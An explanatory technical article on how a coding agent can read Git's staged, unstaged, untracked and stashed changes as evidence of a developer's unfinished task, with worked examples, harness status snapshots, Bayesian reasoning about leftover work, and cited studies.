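# Uncommitted and untracked changes as evidence of a developer's work in progress

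## Where unfinished work sits in a Git repository

Uncommitted changes are edits to a project's files that the developer has not yet recorded in its version history. Git, the version control system most software projects use, keeps that history as a series of commits, each a snapshot of the files with an author and a message. Between commits, the developer's work consists of altered files on a single machine, where finished code is mixed with half-written code and notes that nobody meant to commit.

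Suppose a developer in the middle of such a stretch asks a coding agent to "get the tests passing". A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a repository to carry out a request. From this request alone, the agent can't tell which tests matter or how the developer wants the code to behave. Much of that information is in the uncommitted changes. These changes also have the fewest copies of anything in the repository, so an agent that overwrites them may destroy the only one. How much an agent can learn from a change, and how easily the agent can lose it, depends on where the change sits in Git.

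### From keystroke to commit

A developer is adding a CSV export to a web application, on a branch (a line of development) named `feature/csv-export`. HEAD, Git's pointer to the commit on which the current work builds, points to the latest commit on that branch. The developer opens `src/api.py` and types a new route, the function that will handle requests for the export. While the text exists only in the editor's memory, no Git command can show it. Saving the file puts the route into the working tree, the repository's files as they currently exist on disk.

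At this point Git has still stored nothing. The working tree is not one of the four kinds of data listed in Git's description of its data model: objects (including commits and file contents), references such as branches, the index, and the reflogs, which record where HEAD and the branches have pointed.

After finishing the route, the developer runs `git add src/api.py`. Git copies the file's current content into its object database, the store for file contents and commits. It also enters that content in the index, or staging area, which records what the next commit will contain. According to Git's manual page for the command, later edits reach the next commit only after another `git add`. The developer then starts on the error branch, the code path for failed exports, and saves the file with that branch half written. `src/api.py` now exists in three versions: HEAD has no route, the index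 has the route, and the working tree has the route plus half an error branch.

A plain `git commit` would create a new commit from the version in the index and move HEAD forward. The error branch would remain only in the working tree.

A developer who wrote both parts before staging either could have reached the same state with `git add -p`, which goes through a file's changes one hunk (a contiguous block of changed lines) at a time and prompts the user to stage or skip each one. It can also split a hunk or open it for manual editing. The index holds the same content either way, so an agent cannot tell from it whether the developer selected the route's lines or staged the whole file earlier and kept editing.

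A file in the working tree is untracked if it is not in the index. New files start out untracked and stay that way until someone runs `git add` on them. If an untracked file matches an ignore rule, typically a line in `.gitignore`, Git treats it as ignored and `git status` omits it by default. Projects commonly ignore build output and local settings. An ignored file can still determine whether the tests pass, because test runners read files from disk whether or not Git tracks them.

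Unfinished work can also sit in the stash, where Git stores changes that a developer has set aside. `git stash` saves the state of the working tree and the index, then returns both to HEAD. Git's manual page describes each entry as a commit, with the state of the index recorded in one of its parents, so a stash can preserve the division between staged and unstaged work. The command leaves untracked files in place unless the developer adds `-u`, and ignored files unless the developer adds `-a`. A plain stash before the agent arrived would therefore have left the new test file on disk but moved the code it tests into the stash.

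### Reading the status

A working tree that matches HEAD is clean. One with staged, unstaged or untracked changes is dirty, and `git status --short` gives the quickest view of it. In the developer's repository the command prints five lines:

```
MM src/api.py
 M src/auth.py
M  src/export.py
?? notes.txt
?? tests/test_export.py
```

Each line begins with two status characters. According to Git's manual page for `git status`, the left one compares the index with HEAD and the right one compares the working tree with the index, except during a merge conflict. `M` means modified. `src/export.py` has an `M` only on the left because the developer staged an edit and has not changed the file since. `src/auth.py` has one only on the right because the developer has not staged its single change, a debug print. `src/api.py` has an `M` on both sides because HEAD, the index and the working tree each hold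 a different version of it. The other two lines begin with `??` because their paths are not in the index.

In the short format, a space in a status column means "unchanged", so a script that trims the space at the start of a line makes an unstaged change look almost like a staged one. Git's `--porcelain=v2` format, which is meant for programs, prints a dot instead of the space, so `src/auth.py` would get `.M`.

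Other letters are `A` for a file newly added to the index, `D` for a deletion and `R` for a rename. During an unresolved merge conflict, the two columns instead show what each side of the merge did to the file. In a class exercise from UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, two commits edit the same line of a file, and running `git pull --rebase` leads to the status `UU`, which means modified on both sides. An agent that reads those letters as ordinary staged and unstaged edits makes a serious mistake, because the developer is still combining two histories.

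The status letters do not show how many lines changed. In an example from the `git add` manual page, a file has 403 lines added and 35 deleted in the index, and one more line added and one deleted in the working tree. Its short status would be `MM`, the same as for `src/api.py`.

Some unfinished work does not appear in the five lines. Ignored files are listed, marked `!!`, only if the command includes `--ignored`. Stash entries are also left out; `--show-stash` adds a count of them, and `git stash list` lists them individually. By default, Git collapses an untracked directory with no tracked files into one line, so if `tests/` were new, the status would show `?? tests/` without the names of the files inside. A developer with a very large repository may also have set `status.showUntrackedFiles` to `no`, because searching the disk for new files takes time. That setting would hide both `??`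 lines, including the one for the new test file.

### What the three diffs show

An agent needs `git diff` to see the changed lines themselves. Without arguments, the command compares the working tree with the index. With `--cached` (or its synonym `--staged`), it compares the index with HEAD, and `git diff HEAD` compares the working tree with HEAD. According to the manual page, the `--cached` output shows what a plain `git commit` would record, and the `HEAD` output shows what `git commit -a` would record, which includes every modified tracked file.

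| File | `git diff` | `git diff --cached` | `git diff HEAD` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/api.py` | unfinished error branch | finished route | both, undivided |
| `src/auth.py` | debug print | nothing | debug print |
| `src/export.py` | nothing | the staged edit | the staged edit |
| `tests/test_export.py` | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| `notes.txt` | nothing | nothing | nothing |

People type plain `git diff` most readily, but here it omits the route and the change to `src/export.py`, which make up most of the feature. `git diff HEAD` covers all the tracked files but doesn't separate the work the developer had staged as finished from the unfinished work. It can even miss staged work. If the developer had deleted the route from the file after staging it, `git diff HEAD` would show no route, though the index would still hold it and the next plain `git commit` would record it.

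None of the three shows the contents of an untracked file. Running `git add --intent-to-add` puts an entry without content in the index, so that `git diff` then shows the whole file as new. Staging by hunk with `git add --patch` also skips untracked files. In *Intent to Add*, Erlandsson creates a file that the status lists as `??`, runs `git add --patch`, and sees "No changes." But `--intent-to-add` alters the developer's index, so an agent that only needs to know what is in `tests/test_export.py` can open the file instead.

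### How the state reaches the agent

The model in a coding agent can't read the disk directly. It works through a harness, a program such as Codex CLI, Claude Code or Cursor that supplies its instructions and context and runs its commands. The slides from UT Austin describe one step of this cycle, in which the model issues a command, the harness checks it against its policy and passes it to the operating system, and the output becomes part of the model's next input. Git's state can enter through this cycle when the model issues a Git command, or the harness can include it in the model's context before any work starts.

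Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the current branch, uncommitted changes and recent commit history among the things Claude Code can access when a developer starts it in a directory. An unofficial description, brewpirate's *Context Management*, shows this information as a block of text with the current branch, the main branch, the Git user's name, short-format status lines and a few recent commits. Its sample lists uncommitted changes by file name and status characters, without the changed lines. If `src/api.py` had both staged and unstaged edits, the model would see it marked `MM` but would have to run the diffs to see the edits themselves.

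According to brewpirate, the harness omits the status block outside a Git repository, when one of the Git commands fails, or when the user's settings disable Git instructions. That setting appears to be `includeGitInstructions`, which is on by default. *Claude Code Default Git Instructions* (david-crespo, 2026) contains the instructions it controls, extracted from version 2.1.69. If both accounts are right, a developer who turns the setting off to remove the standard advice on commits also loses the status block.

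Other harnesses include different information. The comments in *koda_core/git.rs*, a source file that prepares such a summary for another agent's system prompt, list the branch, line counts for staged and for unstaged changes, and recent commit subjects, but not untracked files. A summary with only those contents would give the model a better idea of the size of the edits than status letters do, but it would not show that a test file for the export exists, which is a serious omission when the request is "get the tests passing".

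An agent that runs the commands itself can fill these gaps, provided it runs the right ones. UT Austin's slides show six processes starting from a single prompt to Codex, one of which is `git diff -- app/cli.py`, the plain form limited to one file. The same command on `src/api.py` would return only the error branch. To see all the work in the example, an agent would need to run `git status`, `git diff` and `git diff --cached`, and read the two untracked files. It would also need to be in the right directory. A linked worktree, which is a second working directory attached to the same repository, has its own index and HEAD, so an agent working there would see none of the five lines.

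### Why a snapshot goes stale

Claude Code's status block, in the wording that brewpirate reproduces, includes a notice that it "will not update during the conversation". The source comments of *atomcode-core 4.23.1*, part of an open-source terminal agent that takes its snapshot the same way, explain why a harness would leave the block unchanged. Nearly every action the agent takes changes the status, so refreshing the block each turn would change the opening of the prompt. The model provider could then no longer reuse its earlier processing of that opening (the prompt cache), and the user would pay for the full text again every turn. The harness therefore reads the status only when the session starts or the agent changes directory.

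The snapshot then goes out of date as both the developer and the agent change files. The developer may delete the debug print in one window while the agent works in another, which leaves `src/auth.py` unmodified though the block still lists it as changed. The agent's own edits also change files that the block still lists in their earlier state. Often the status letters would be the same after a change. If the agent rewrites the half-finished error branch, `src/api.py` is `MM` before and after, and only a new diff shows that the content has changed.

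A snapshot can also be wrong from the first message. In *&lt;git_status&gt; system prompt stale in new AI chat*, KamilTheDev describes asking one model in Cursor to implement a feature and then undoing everything with Cursor's revert function, after which Git listed no changes. In a new chat, a different model given the same prompt treated the feature as work the user had already done and referred to files that no longer existed. When the user asked, the model reported a status block that still listed the old changes, while `git status` in the terminal showed none. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence on its own, but here the terminal output is consistent with it, and a reply on the thread reports replicating the bug. The fresh `git status` exposed the error, but it was run only after the model had gone wrong and the user had prompted the check.

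The developer's wording can also lead an agent to miss uncommitted work. In *Using Git with coding agents*, Willison recommends opening a new session by telling the agent to look at recent changes, which he says makes it run `git log` and load the modified code and commit messages into its context. This is good advice for committed work, but `git log` lists only commits. On `feature/csv-export`, it would omit the route, the error branch and the new test file, because none of them has been committed. Willison reports this behavior from experience and did not measure how often it happens. An agent with a status block in its context at least has the file names to correct for the omission. A developer who wants the agent to start from work in progress does better to ask for "uncommitted changes" and mention the untracked files.

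## What staged, unstaged and untracked changes say about the current task

An agent that has run `git status` and the diffs knows which lines differ from the last commit, but it still has to work out why. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), a paper on reviewing code written by AI assistants, distinguishes a summary of what changed from the intent, or reason, behind the change. Its method infers intent from sources such as the developer's conversation with the agent, the change's title and test plan, and linked task documents. Half-finished work usually has no title or test plan yet, so the agent has to rely on the request, the content of the changes, and whether each one is staged, unstaged or untracked.

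### Staged and unstaged edits

Staging takes a deliberate command, so a staged hunk is good evidence that the developer considers the change ready to commit. In the CSV export example, the route in `src/api.py` and the edit to `src/export.py` are both staged. An agent should have a specific reason to rewrite either.

The next commit doesn't always continue the current feature, though. *D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) describes `git absorb`, which distributes staged changes as fixes to the earlier commits that last modified the same lines. A developer who uses it might stage a corrected column name that belongs to a commit from two days ago. That hunk is finished, but it is poor evidence of the current task. Developers also stage things by accident, which Willison lists among the common ways to get into a mess with Git.

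An unstaged edit is usually either still changing or deliberately left out of the next commit. The strength of this evidence depends on the developer's habits. Someone who always commits with `git commit -a` never stages edits beforehand, so even finished edits to tracked files stay unstaged until the commit. In the example, two files have staged content, so this developer evidently does stage work, and the unstaged error branch and debug print are probably either still changing or left out on purpose.

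An agent shouldn't assume that unstaged changes are unfinished. The debug print is unstaged, but it is complete, and the developer will probably delete it. *Lightning Talk*, a developer's note on `git add -p`, recommends staging by hunk partly because it keeps debugging code out of a commit. An agent that mistook the print for unfinished work might try to finish it by building a proper logging system.

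### Partly staged files

In `src/api.py`, the developer has staged the route but not the error branch, so probably only the route is settled. The agent couldn't infer this from a list of file names.

But Git's *Interactive Staging* recommends staging by hunk to divide a large set of changes into several focused commits, so the staged and unstaged parts of a file may both be finished and belong to different commits. The agent has to read the code to tell whether the unstaged part is finished. An error branch that catches an exception and does nothing with it is probably unfinished, whereas a complete, tested function may just belong in a separate commit.

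The developer's intent is harder to infer when the same line has different values in the index and the working tree. Suppose the developer stages a timeout of 30 seconds, then lowers it to one second in the working tree so that exports fail quickly during testing. The one-second value is newer, but the developer means to keep the staged one. An agent that assumed the working tree was further along would build on a temporary setting.

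The staged version may also be untested. With `git add -p`, a developer can assemble a version in the index that never existed on disk, where test runners normally read files. Staging is therefore evidence of the developer's judgment, and an agent checking whether the staged code works has to test that version.

### New and deleted files

Untracked source and test files often contain the newest part of a feature. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* explains that Git doesn't include new files automatically so that developers won't commit generated files by accident. The `??` lines can therefore list both a feature's newest code and files that nobody intends to keep. File names and imports help the agent tell them apart. For example, the name `tests/test_export.py` matches `src/export.py`, and the agent can open the test file to see whether it calls the new route.

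If the staged version of `src/export.py` imported a new, untracked module, `src/csv_format.py`, the import would show that the module belongs to the feature. But a plain `git commit` would record the import without the module, and the code would fail on a colleague's machine. The developer may have forgotten to add the file or may be waiting until it is finished, and Git marks it `??` in both cases.

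A developer may have deleted a file deliberately. If they removed `src/old_export.py` because new code replaces it, older tests that import it may fail. An agent asked to "get the tests passing" could restore the file, but this would undo part of the developer's work. The tests probably need to change instead. A staged deletion is stronger evidence that the developer meant to remove the file than an unstaged one, since they have also selected the deletion for the next commit.

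Some apparent deletions are renames. Git does not record renames but infers them by comparing files. If the developer renames `src/old_export.py` in a file manager, the short status shows an unstaged deletion of the old path and an untracked file at the new one. Restoring the "missing" file would leave two copies. `git rm --cached` stages a deletion but leaves the file on disk. Developers use it to stop tracking a file, such as a large log that they added by mistake.

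### Interrupted operations and stashed work

When a merge or rebase hits a conflict, Git stops and writes both versions of the conflicting lines into the file, with marker lines around them. If an agent finds those markers, or the status letters for a conflict, finishing the interrupted operation is probably the most urgent task in the repository, even if the branch is named for a different task.

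Git's status letters are easy to misread. In a commit titled *docs*, which reworded the manual's explanation of them, brian m. carlson wrote that the table had been unclear even to some Git contributors, and that users couldn't work out how to detect merge conflicts programmatically. The code `DU`, for example, means "deleted by us" in Git's table. During a rebase, Git replays the developer's commits on top of another branch, and "us" refers to that other branch. `DU` then means that the other branch deleted a file the developer had modified. An agent that took "us" to mean the developer would wrongly conclude that the developer had deleted the file.

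Once a developer has resolved every conflict in a merge and staged the results, the short form of `git status` shows ordinary staged modifications instead of conflict letters. The long form still reports that a merge is in progress, and the next commit will join the two histories. *Git-Assistant* (2026) describes a tool that turns requests into Git commands, on the principle that the right commands depend largely on the state of the repository. The tool's description of that state includes the branches, the modified and untracked files, the latest commits and a graph of the history, but not whether a merge or rebase is in progress. The tool can therefore miss an unfinished merge, even though a request to "commit this" has a different effect during one.

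By default, Git labels a stash entry "WIP on" followed by the name of the branch where the developer ran `git stash`, so an entry labelled with `feature/csv-export` may contain an earlier part of the export. However, the work may belong on a different branch. A developer who starts the export on `main` by mistake and stashes it before switching branches gets an entry labelled "WIP on main". `git stash show -p` prints the changes themselves, which are better evidence than the label.

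### Four questions about the work in progress

An agent can use staged, unstaged and untracked changes to infer which task the developer is working on, how far along it is, which changes belong to it, and what comes next. A change can be good evidence for one of these and nearly useless for another.

Suppose the agent now reads everything in the example. The staged edit to `src/export.py` adds a function that turns database rows into CSV text, and the new route calls it. The error branch catches a failed export but doesn't return a response yet. `tests/test_export.py` has one test for a successful export and another that expects a JSON error message when an export fails. `notes.txt` has two lines, "errors as JSON, like /reports" and "later: Excel?". The debug print in `src/auth.py` shows the user's ID during the permission check.

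The developer is adding a CSV export. The branch name suggests this, but it would be weak evidence alone because developers often start something new without changing branches. The route, the function, the test file and the notes also all concern exports, so "the tests" in the developer's request almost certainly include the two new ones.

The developer seems to regard the route and the CSV function as finished. The error branch is half written, and tests exist for both successful and failed exports. The agent can easily check its reading by running them. If it is right, the test for a successful export will pass and the one for a failed export will fail. If both fail, the staged code is less finished than it looked.

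Researchers have worked for years on how to tell which changes belong to the same task, because developers often put several tasks into one commit. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (2015) describes a tool that records a developer's edits and groups them by activity before a commit. The developer can then move changes between groups. *Atomizer* (2026) uses a language model for the same problem. Its prompt directs the model to work out what changed, then how, then why, and asks for a category and a short statement of intent. Muto and colleagues argue that an automatic split rarely matches what the developer had in mind, because organizations and projects differ in what they count as a single task.

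It helps an agent to separate what belongs to the task from what belongs in the commit. The debug print may well be part of the task, if the developer added it to find out why the application refused someone's export. It could equally come from an unrelated login problem, and the diff alone isn't enough to tell which. Either way, it probably doesn't belong in the commit. `notes.txt` probably doesn't either, but it is very useful for the task. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. In the example, the notes explain how errors should look and suggest that an Excel export is outside the current task.

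The agent should next finish the error branch so that it returns a JSON message in the same form as the existing `/reports` route. The half-written code, the failing test and the notes all point to this.

Such agreement matters because the location of the latest edit is a poor guide by itself. Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* reports that 12 developers at one company made their first edit in the method they had last edited in only 17 percent of 1,213 recorded sessions. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that programmers may prefer to stop at a natural boundary, in which case the next step would often be somewhere else. They couldn't separate resumed tasks from new ones, so the figure may understate how often people continue where they stopped. Still, an agent has better grounds for continuing where the code is visibly incomplete than in the file with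 the latest timestamp.

Incomplete code can be a deliberate reminder of where to resume. *Programmer Interrupted* reports that some programmers insert a compile error so that they can't miss the place. It also describes reading a diff as a cumbersome last resort for recovering one's train of thought. An agent can read a diff much faster than a person can, but it can't use the diff to recall the plan behind the changes, as the developer can, because it never knew the plan.

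Some systems predict the next edit from earlier ones without any instructions. Lu, Huo and colleagues (*Next Edit Prediction*, 2025) gave models all but one of the small edits from a commit and asked for the remaining one. On 210 hand-picked commits, the best models from mid-2025 found the right place about 80 percent of the time, and the best exact-match score was 51 percent. The conditions were favorable because each edit added at most five lines and the researchers had chosen commits whose edits clearly belonged together. Git doesn't record the order in which a developer typed a commit's changes, so the test is closer to finding a missing edit than to predicting the next one.

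Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *NES*, knew the order of the edits because they recorded them as developers made them. Their small, fast models predicted the location of an edit correctly 75.6 percent of the time and the exact edit 27.7 percent of the time. At Ant Group, where more than 20,000 developers used the system, they accepted about 52 percent of suggested locations and 43 percent of suggested edits. In both studies, location was easier to predict than content. This suggests that a coding agent should rely on uncommitted changes more to decide where to work than what to write, and should look to the tests, the notes and the request to decide what to write. Chen and colleagues also trained their models to suggest nothing when earlier edits gave no basis for a prediction. In that situation, a coding agent can ask the developer.

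The agent in the example could also get the failing test to pass by changing the test, as developers often do. *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?*, a 2012 field study by Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, found that 40 percent of test fixes involved changes to the tests. The researchers counted a fix this way if the developer had changed anything in the test's package before the test passed, so the true share may be lower. An old test can fail because the requirements have changed, in which case the test needs fixing. Here the agent should change the code, because the export test is new and agrees with the notes, and the code it checks is visibly incomplete.

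### Edits that never reach a commit

Negara and colleagues mainly studied how much of a developer's work is missing from version control. They recorded 1,652 hours of work in the programming environments of 24 Java developers, including students, interns and open-source programmers. Among the 15 developers whose commits they could observe, an average of 37 percent of changes never reached version control because the developer overwrote or deleted them first.

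Some of these lost changes were trivial, such as commenting out a line or undoing a previous edit. Negara and colleagues classified 78 percent of the lost changes as genuine changes to the code, which would make up roughly 29 percent of all changes. However, they counted small edits rather than ideas. If a developer adjusted the same number three times before committing, the first two adjustments counted as lost. The study also predates coding agents, which can rewrite a whole file in one step.

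For example, once the developer deletes the debug print, the commits will contain no sign that anyone was investigating the permission check. Until then, an agent can see it in the working tree and ask why it is there. Commit history is also selective because developers can combine, rewrite and remove commits after making them, which is why Willison describes it as a "deliberately authored story". Uncommitted changes lack the explanation that a good commit message gives, but because they predate this editing, they include abandoned attempts and temporary code that the finished history leaves out.

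A working tree is still only one snapshot, so if the developer has tried three versions of the error branch, the agent sees only the third. To recover the others, a tool has to record edits as they happen. *KOALA* (2025) does this in JetBrains programming environments and can save the code after every keystroke. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a VS Code extension that keeps a hidden Git repository beside the developer's own. The extension commits there whenever the developer saves a file, and also captures unsaved edits. In a two-week course project, it recorded 8,239 code edits from 41 students.

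He and colleagues present this as a demonstration of their tool, but one of their examples shows what a single snapshot would miss. A student spent 11 minutes cycling through the same error three times, because each of the AI assistant's fixes led to a new error and then back to the original. An agent that saw only the final diff would find one plausible fix, with no sign that similar ones had already failed, and might well propose another like them.

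### Why a clean working tree says little

A working tree can be clean for different reasons. The developer may have just cloned the repository, committed a finished feature, stashed a half-finished one, or thrown away a failed attempt. Some developers commit unfinished work under a message such as "WIP" before they go home, which leaves a clean tree in the middle of a task. The current work may also be in a linked worktree or unsaved in an editor.

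An agent can check for stash entries with `git stash list` and for linked worktrees with `git worktree list`. It can also look at the latest commits on the branch, which may include one marked as unfinished. The reflog shows whether the developer has recently committed, switched branches or moved the branch back to an earlier commit. If none of these checks finds anything, the developer may be about to start something new. The agent then has only the request to work from. If the request is "get the tests passing", the best first step is to run the tests and see which fail.

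## How far uncommitted changes can be trusted as evidence

Suppose the developer with the half-written CSV export types "Finish this off" instead of "get the tests passing". The uncommitted changes suggest that "this" means the export. But the developer has also been looking into a login bug this week, and the export code may be left over from earlier work. Bayes' rule shows how much the changes should raise the agent's confidence that the developer means the export.

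For each possible meaning of the request, the rule needs a prior, which is how probable that meaning was before the agent looked at the working tree. It also needs the probability of finding these changes if that meaning is the right one. All the numbers here are invented. Say the prior is 0.4 for the export and 0.6 for the login bug. If the developer is working on the export, the probability of finding changes like these is 0.6, since they might instead have committed or stashed the work. If the developer is working on the login bug, it is only 0.05, because this developer rarely leaves other work lying about. The probability that "this" means the export is then:

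```
(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.27 ≈ 0.89
```

Now suppose the developer often leaves old export work in the tree, so that the 0.05 becomes 0.3:

```
(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57
```

The diff is the same in both cases and fits the export equally well. The cases differ only in how often such changes appear when the developer is doing something else. In the first case, the changes are 12 times as likely when the developer is working on the export as when they are working on the login bug. In the second, they are only twice as likely, and at a probability of 0.57 the agent has learned little from running `git status`.

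An agent can also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. The route, the test file and the notes all suggest that the developer is still working on the export. If each is twice as likely in that case, an agent that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by eight and arrives at a probability of 0.84. But a developer who had dropped the export would have left all three behind together, so once the agent has seen one, the other two add little, and the probability should stay close to 0.57.

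The agent seldom knows how often a particular developer leaves old work behind, but it can get some idea from the repository. If half the untracked files are months old and the stash holds a dozen forgotten entries, leftovers are common, and the agent should give any one change less weight as evidence of current work.

### Inferring what people want from the state of the world

The general idea comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019), which argues that when a robot enters an environment where people have been acting, the state of that environment already reflects what they want. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

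Their algorithm considers different goals Alice might have had. For each one, it simulates the ways she could have acted and works out how probable the observed state would be as a result:

```
p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(τ | θ) over every past τ that ends in s₀
```

Here s₀ is the observed state, θ is a set of weights describing what Alice values, and τ is one possible course of events. The algorithm assumes that Alice usually, though not always, chooses actions that serve her goals, and it searches for the θ that makes s₀ most probable. In the export example, 0.6 and 0.05 are the values of p(s₀ | θ).

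One of the tests resembles the situation of a coding agent that finds unfinished work. The robot is given no task. It sees apple trees and a basket holding two apples, and it knows the basket was empty earlier. The algorithm infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, and the robot continues picking. A coding agent that finishes a half-written error branch makes the same kind of inference. For tracked files, the agent can also get the earlier state from Git, at HEAD.

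The idea fails in other tests. In one, the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, so its being unbroken is no evidence of what she wants, and the robot breaks it. Similarly, if nothing in the export would have led the developer to open `src/billing.py`, the lack of edits there is no evidence of how they want billing to work. In another test, one battery is missing and a toy train is running, and the algorithm can't determine whether Alice wants the train to run or just wants fewer batteries. Likewise, a developer who replaces one library with another may want the new one's features or may only want to be rid of the old one.

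Shah and colleagues also point out that the inferred goal will probably rate the observed state as the best one possible, so a robot that followed it alone would often do nothing. Doing nothing is reasonable when the vases are unbroken, but wrong when code stops in the middle of a function. Their solution was to combine the inferred goal with an explicit, incomplete instruction. A coding agent can use the developer's request as that instruction, though a request like "Finish this off" gives it very little detail.

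The experiments took place in small artificial environments, and the researchers told the algorithm how each environment worked and which features of it might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models to simulate human actions backwards in time, and reproduced a skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state. But that state came from a policy that already performed the skill optimally, whereas a working tree in the middle of a task is much less tidy.

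Shah and colleagues note that without knowledge of how the environment works, it is hard to tell whether a person produced some feature of the state. Their algorithm could ignore the toy train's position because its model of the environment included the train moving by itself. Such knowledge matters a great deal for code, because formatters, package managers and Git extensions change a repository in much the same way. An agent has to recognize their changes before it can infer anything from the rest.

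### Old work and mixed tasks

Developers often have more than one task in progress. *Atomizer* cites earlier studies in which 11 to 40 percent of commits in real repositories mixed several unrelated concerns. Working trees are probably mixed at least as often, because developers can sort their changes when they commit, and many uncommitted changes haven't been sorted yet. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their recordings of developers' edits, since a developer might finish one task and immediately start an unrelated one. They had a language model judge whether each edit followed from the ones before it, to find the cases in which their system should suggest nothing.

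If the debug print in `src/auth.py` comes from work on the login bug, the working tree contains changes from both tasks. The export would then have more changed lines only because a new feature needs more code than an investigation does. The number of changed lines is therefore poor evidence of what the developer is working on now.

Abandoned experiments are harder to recognize from the diff. An export feature that the developer gave up on last month may consist of a finished route, half an error branch and a failing test, just like one they are writing this afternoon. Modification times are more useful. If the developer last saved every export file three weeks ago and saved `src/auth.py` ten minutes ago, it becomes much more likely that they are working on the login bug.

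To continue with invented numbers, suppose the probability that "this" means the export starts at 0.57. Suppose also that the export files would be this old with probability 0.1 if the developer were working on the export, and 0.7 if the export were left over. The probability that "this" means the export then falls to 0.16, so a quick check of the files' age has outweighed everything in the diff.

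An old modification time is better evidence of when a developer last worked on a file than a recent one. A file dated three weeks ago has usually not been changed since. But Git writes files with the current time, so when a developer runs `git stash pop` to bring back last month's work, the restored files look new. Running a formatter over the whole project can also make old work look new. An agent that finds twenty files with almost the same timestamp should suspect that one command wrote them all.

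The branch name is useful mainly alongside the changes. When a developer switches branches, Git carries uncommitted changes along if they don't conflict with the files on the new branch. If the agent finds uncommitted export code on a branch named `fix/login-timeout`, the developer probably brought it from another branch. On `feature/csv-export`, the name matches the changes, but both could be left over from the same abandoned task.

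Recent conversation is usually the best check because it can settle what "this" refers to. If the developer's last message was about users being logged out, the export changes have to be very strong evidence to outweigh it. If the last message asked how the CSV should quote commas, the agent hardly needs the diff to identify the task, though the diff still shows which parts exist. An agent in a new session has no conversation to use, so it depends most on the working tree despite knowing least about how the tree got that way.

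### Changes made by tools

A tool can make changes unrelated to the current task. If a formatter runs every time the developer saves, its changes are about as likely when the developer is working on the export as when they are working on the login bug. The two probabilities in Bayes' rule are then nearly equal, so the agent's prior should barely change, however many files the formatter touched.

Line endings are a common example. Windows programs often end each line with two characters where Linux programs use one, so an editor that converts a file can make Git show every line as removed and added again. `git diff --ignore-cr-at-eol` hides this difference. The broader option `-w` ignores all whitespace, so it could hide a real change in behavior in a Python file such as `src/api.py`, where indentation determines which statements belong to an `if` block.

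Formatters also split long lines and replace quotation marks, and no whitespace option ignores those changes. An agent can check for them by running the project's formatter on a temporary copy of the file from HEAD and comparing the result with the working tree. If the two match, the formatter can account for the entire change. If they differ, the agent should read the remaining differences, which could include an edit such as a one-line debug print that is easy to miss among 300 reformatted lines.

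Generated files need different treatment, because they often result from a developer's decision. When a developer adds a CSV library, the package manager may rewrite hundreds of lines in a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency. The developer's decision appears in the line that names the new library in the project's list of dependencies. The lock file confirms that someone ran the package manager, but the number of changed lines doesn't indicate how important the change is. Other generated files appear without any such decision. Running a test suite can leave coverage reports and updated reference output, and an agent's own test run can create them too.

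Git sometimes reports a file as modified although its content is unchanged. Git LFS, an extension for large files, commits a short text pointer in place of each file and stores the content separately. Aident AI's *Codex Git LFS Files Look Modified* describes an open issue in which Git marked 154 LFS files as modified in a linked worktree on Windows, though each file matched its recorded identifier. The index had recorded the size of the pointers, 131 bytes each, but the full files were on disk. Three other files, which held metadata for the Unity game engine, had separate changes that the developer needed to keep.

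An agent that judged by the number of files would have concluded that the developer was replacing images and other assets, while one that dismissed the whole list as a Git LFS problem would have missed the three real changes. Aident AI, which sells tools for agents, recommends checking a representative file first. `git show HEAD:<file>` prints the committed pointer, and `git lfs pointer --file=<file>` builds one from the file on disk. If the two pointers have the same identifier and size, the file's content matches the committed version. To check all 154 files, an agent would have to repeat the comparison for each one, which a short script can do.

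The account relays a single issue, but first-hand reports describe similar symptoms elsewhere. In GitLab's *Working directory not clean in CI job (LFS files)*, a build script failed because Git marked a small fraction of the LFS files as modified during an automated job, while no developer was editing them. In *How can I avoid `git checkout -b` marking git LFS files*, a user created a new branch and found all their LFS files listed as modified. Each file's identifier was the same before and after, but the listing showed its storage changing from LFS to Git. Although the content was the same, committing the changes would have put the large files themselves into Git's history. An agent can therefore do harm by committing such changes, even if it is right that the developer edited nothing.

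### What researchers have measured

Several recent studies test how well language models can infer the purpose of a change, though each measures something slightly different from what an agent does with a dirty working tree. *From Code Review to Code Critique*, a study from Meta, uses 121 changes written by AI assistants. For each change, a member of the research team read the conversation and related documents, then wrote down the developer's intents. The researchers compared two ways of having Opus 4.5 infer those intents, one with a single prompt and one with several steps in which the model could look for more context.

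| | Single prompt | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of inferred intents that were right) | 0.846 | 0.880 |
| Recall (share of the developer's intents it found) | 0.887 | 0.876 |
| F1 (combined score) | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Tokens used | 8,089 | 52,191 |
| Time in seconds | 22.6 | 52.3 |

The several-step approach raised F1 by 0.016 and used more than six times as many tokens. Both scores are high, but neither measures how well a model infers purpose from a diff, because the researchers deliberately gave the model the conversation and other text about the change without the code change itself. The exact scores are also less certain because another language model judged whether each answer matched. The result supports giving recent conversation a lot of weight, but it provides little evidence about how an agent would perform with only changed files to work from.

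A second experiment in the same study did use the code. A model summarized each of 118 changes from its diff, and another step compared the summary with the inferred intent and placed the change in one of five categories, from perfect alignment to major drift. The system did well at the extremes, with F1 scores of 0.889 and 0.812. It scored 0.341 and 0.409 for moderate and significant drift, the categories that include changes that only partly satisfy the developer's intent. Most of its mistakes were off by one category, but half-finished work by definition only partly satisfies an intent, so an agent could have similar trouble judging how much of the export remains.

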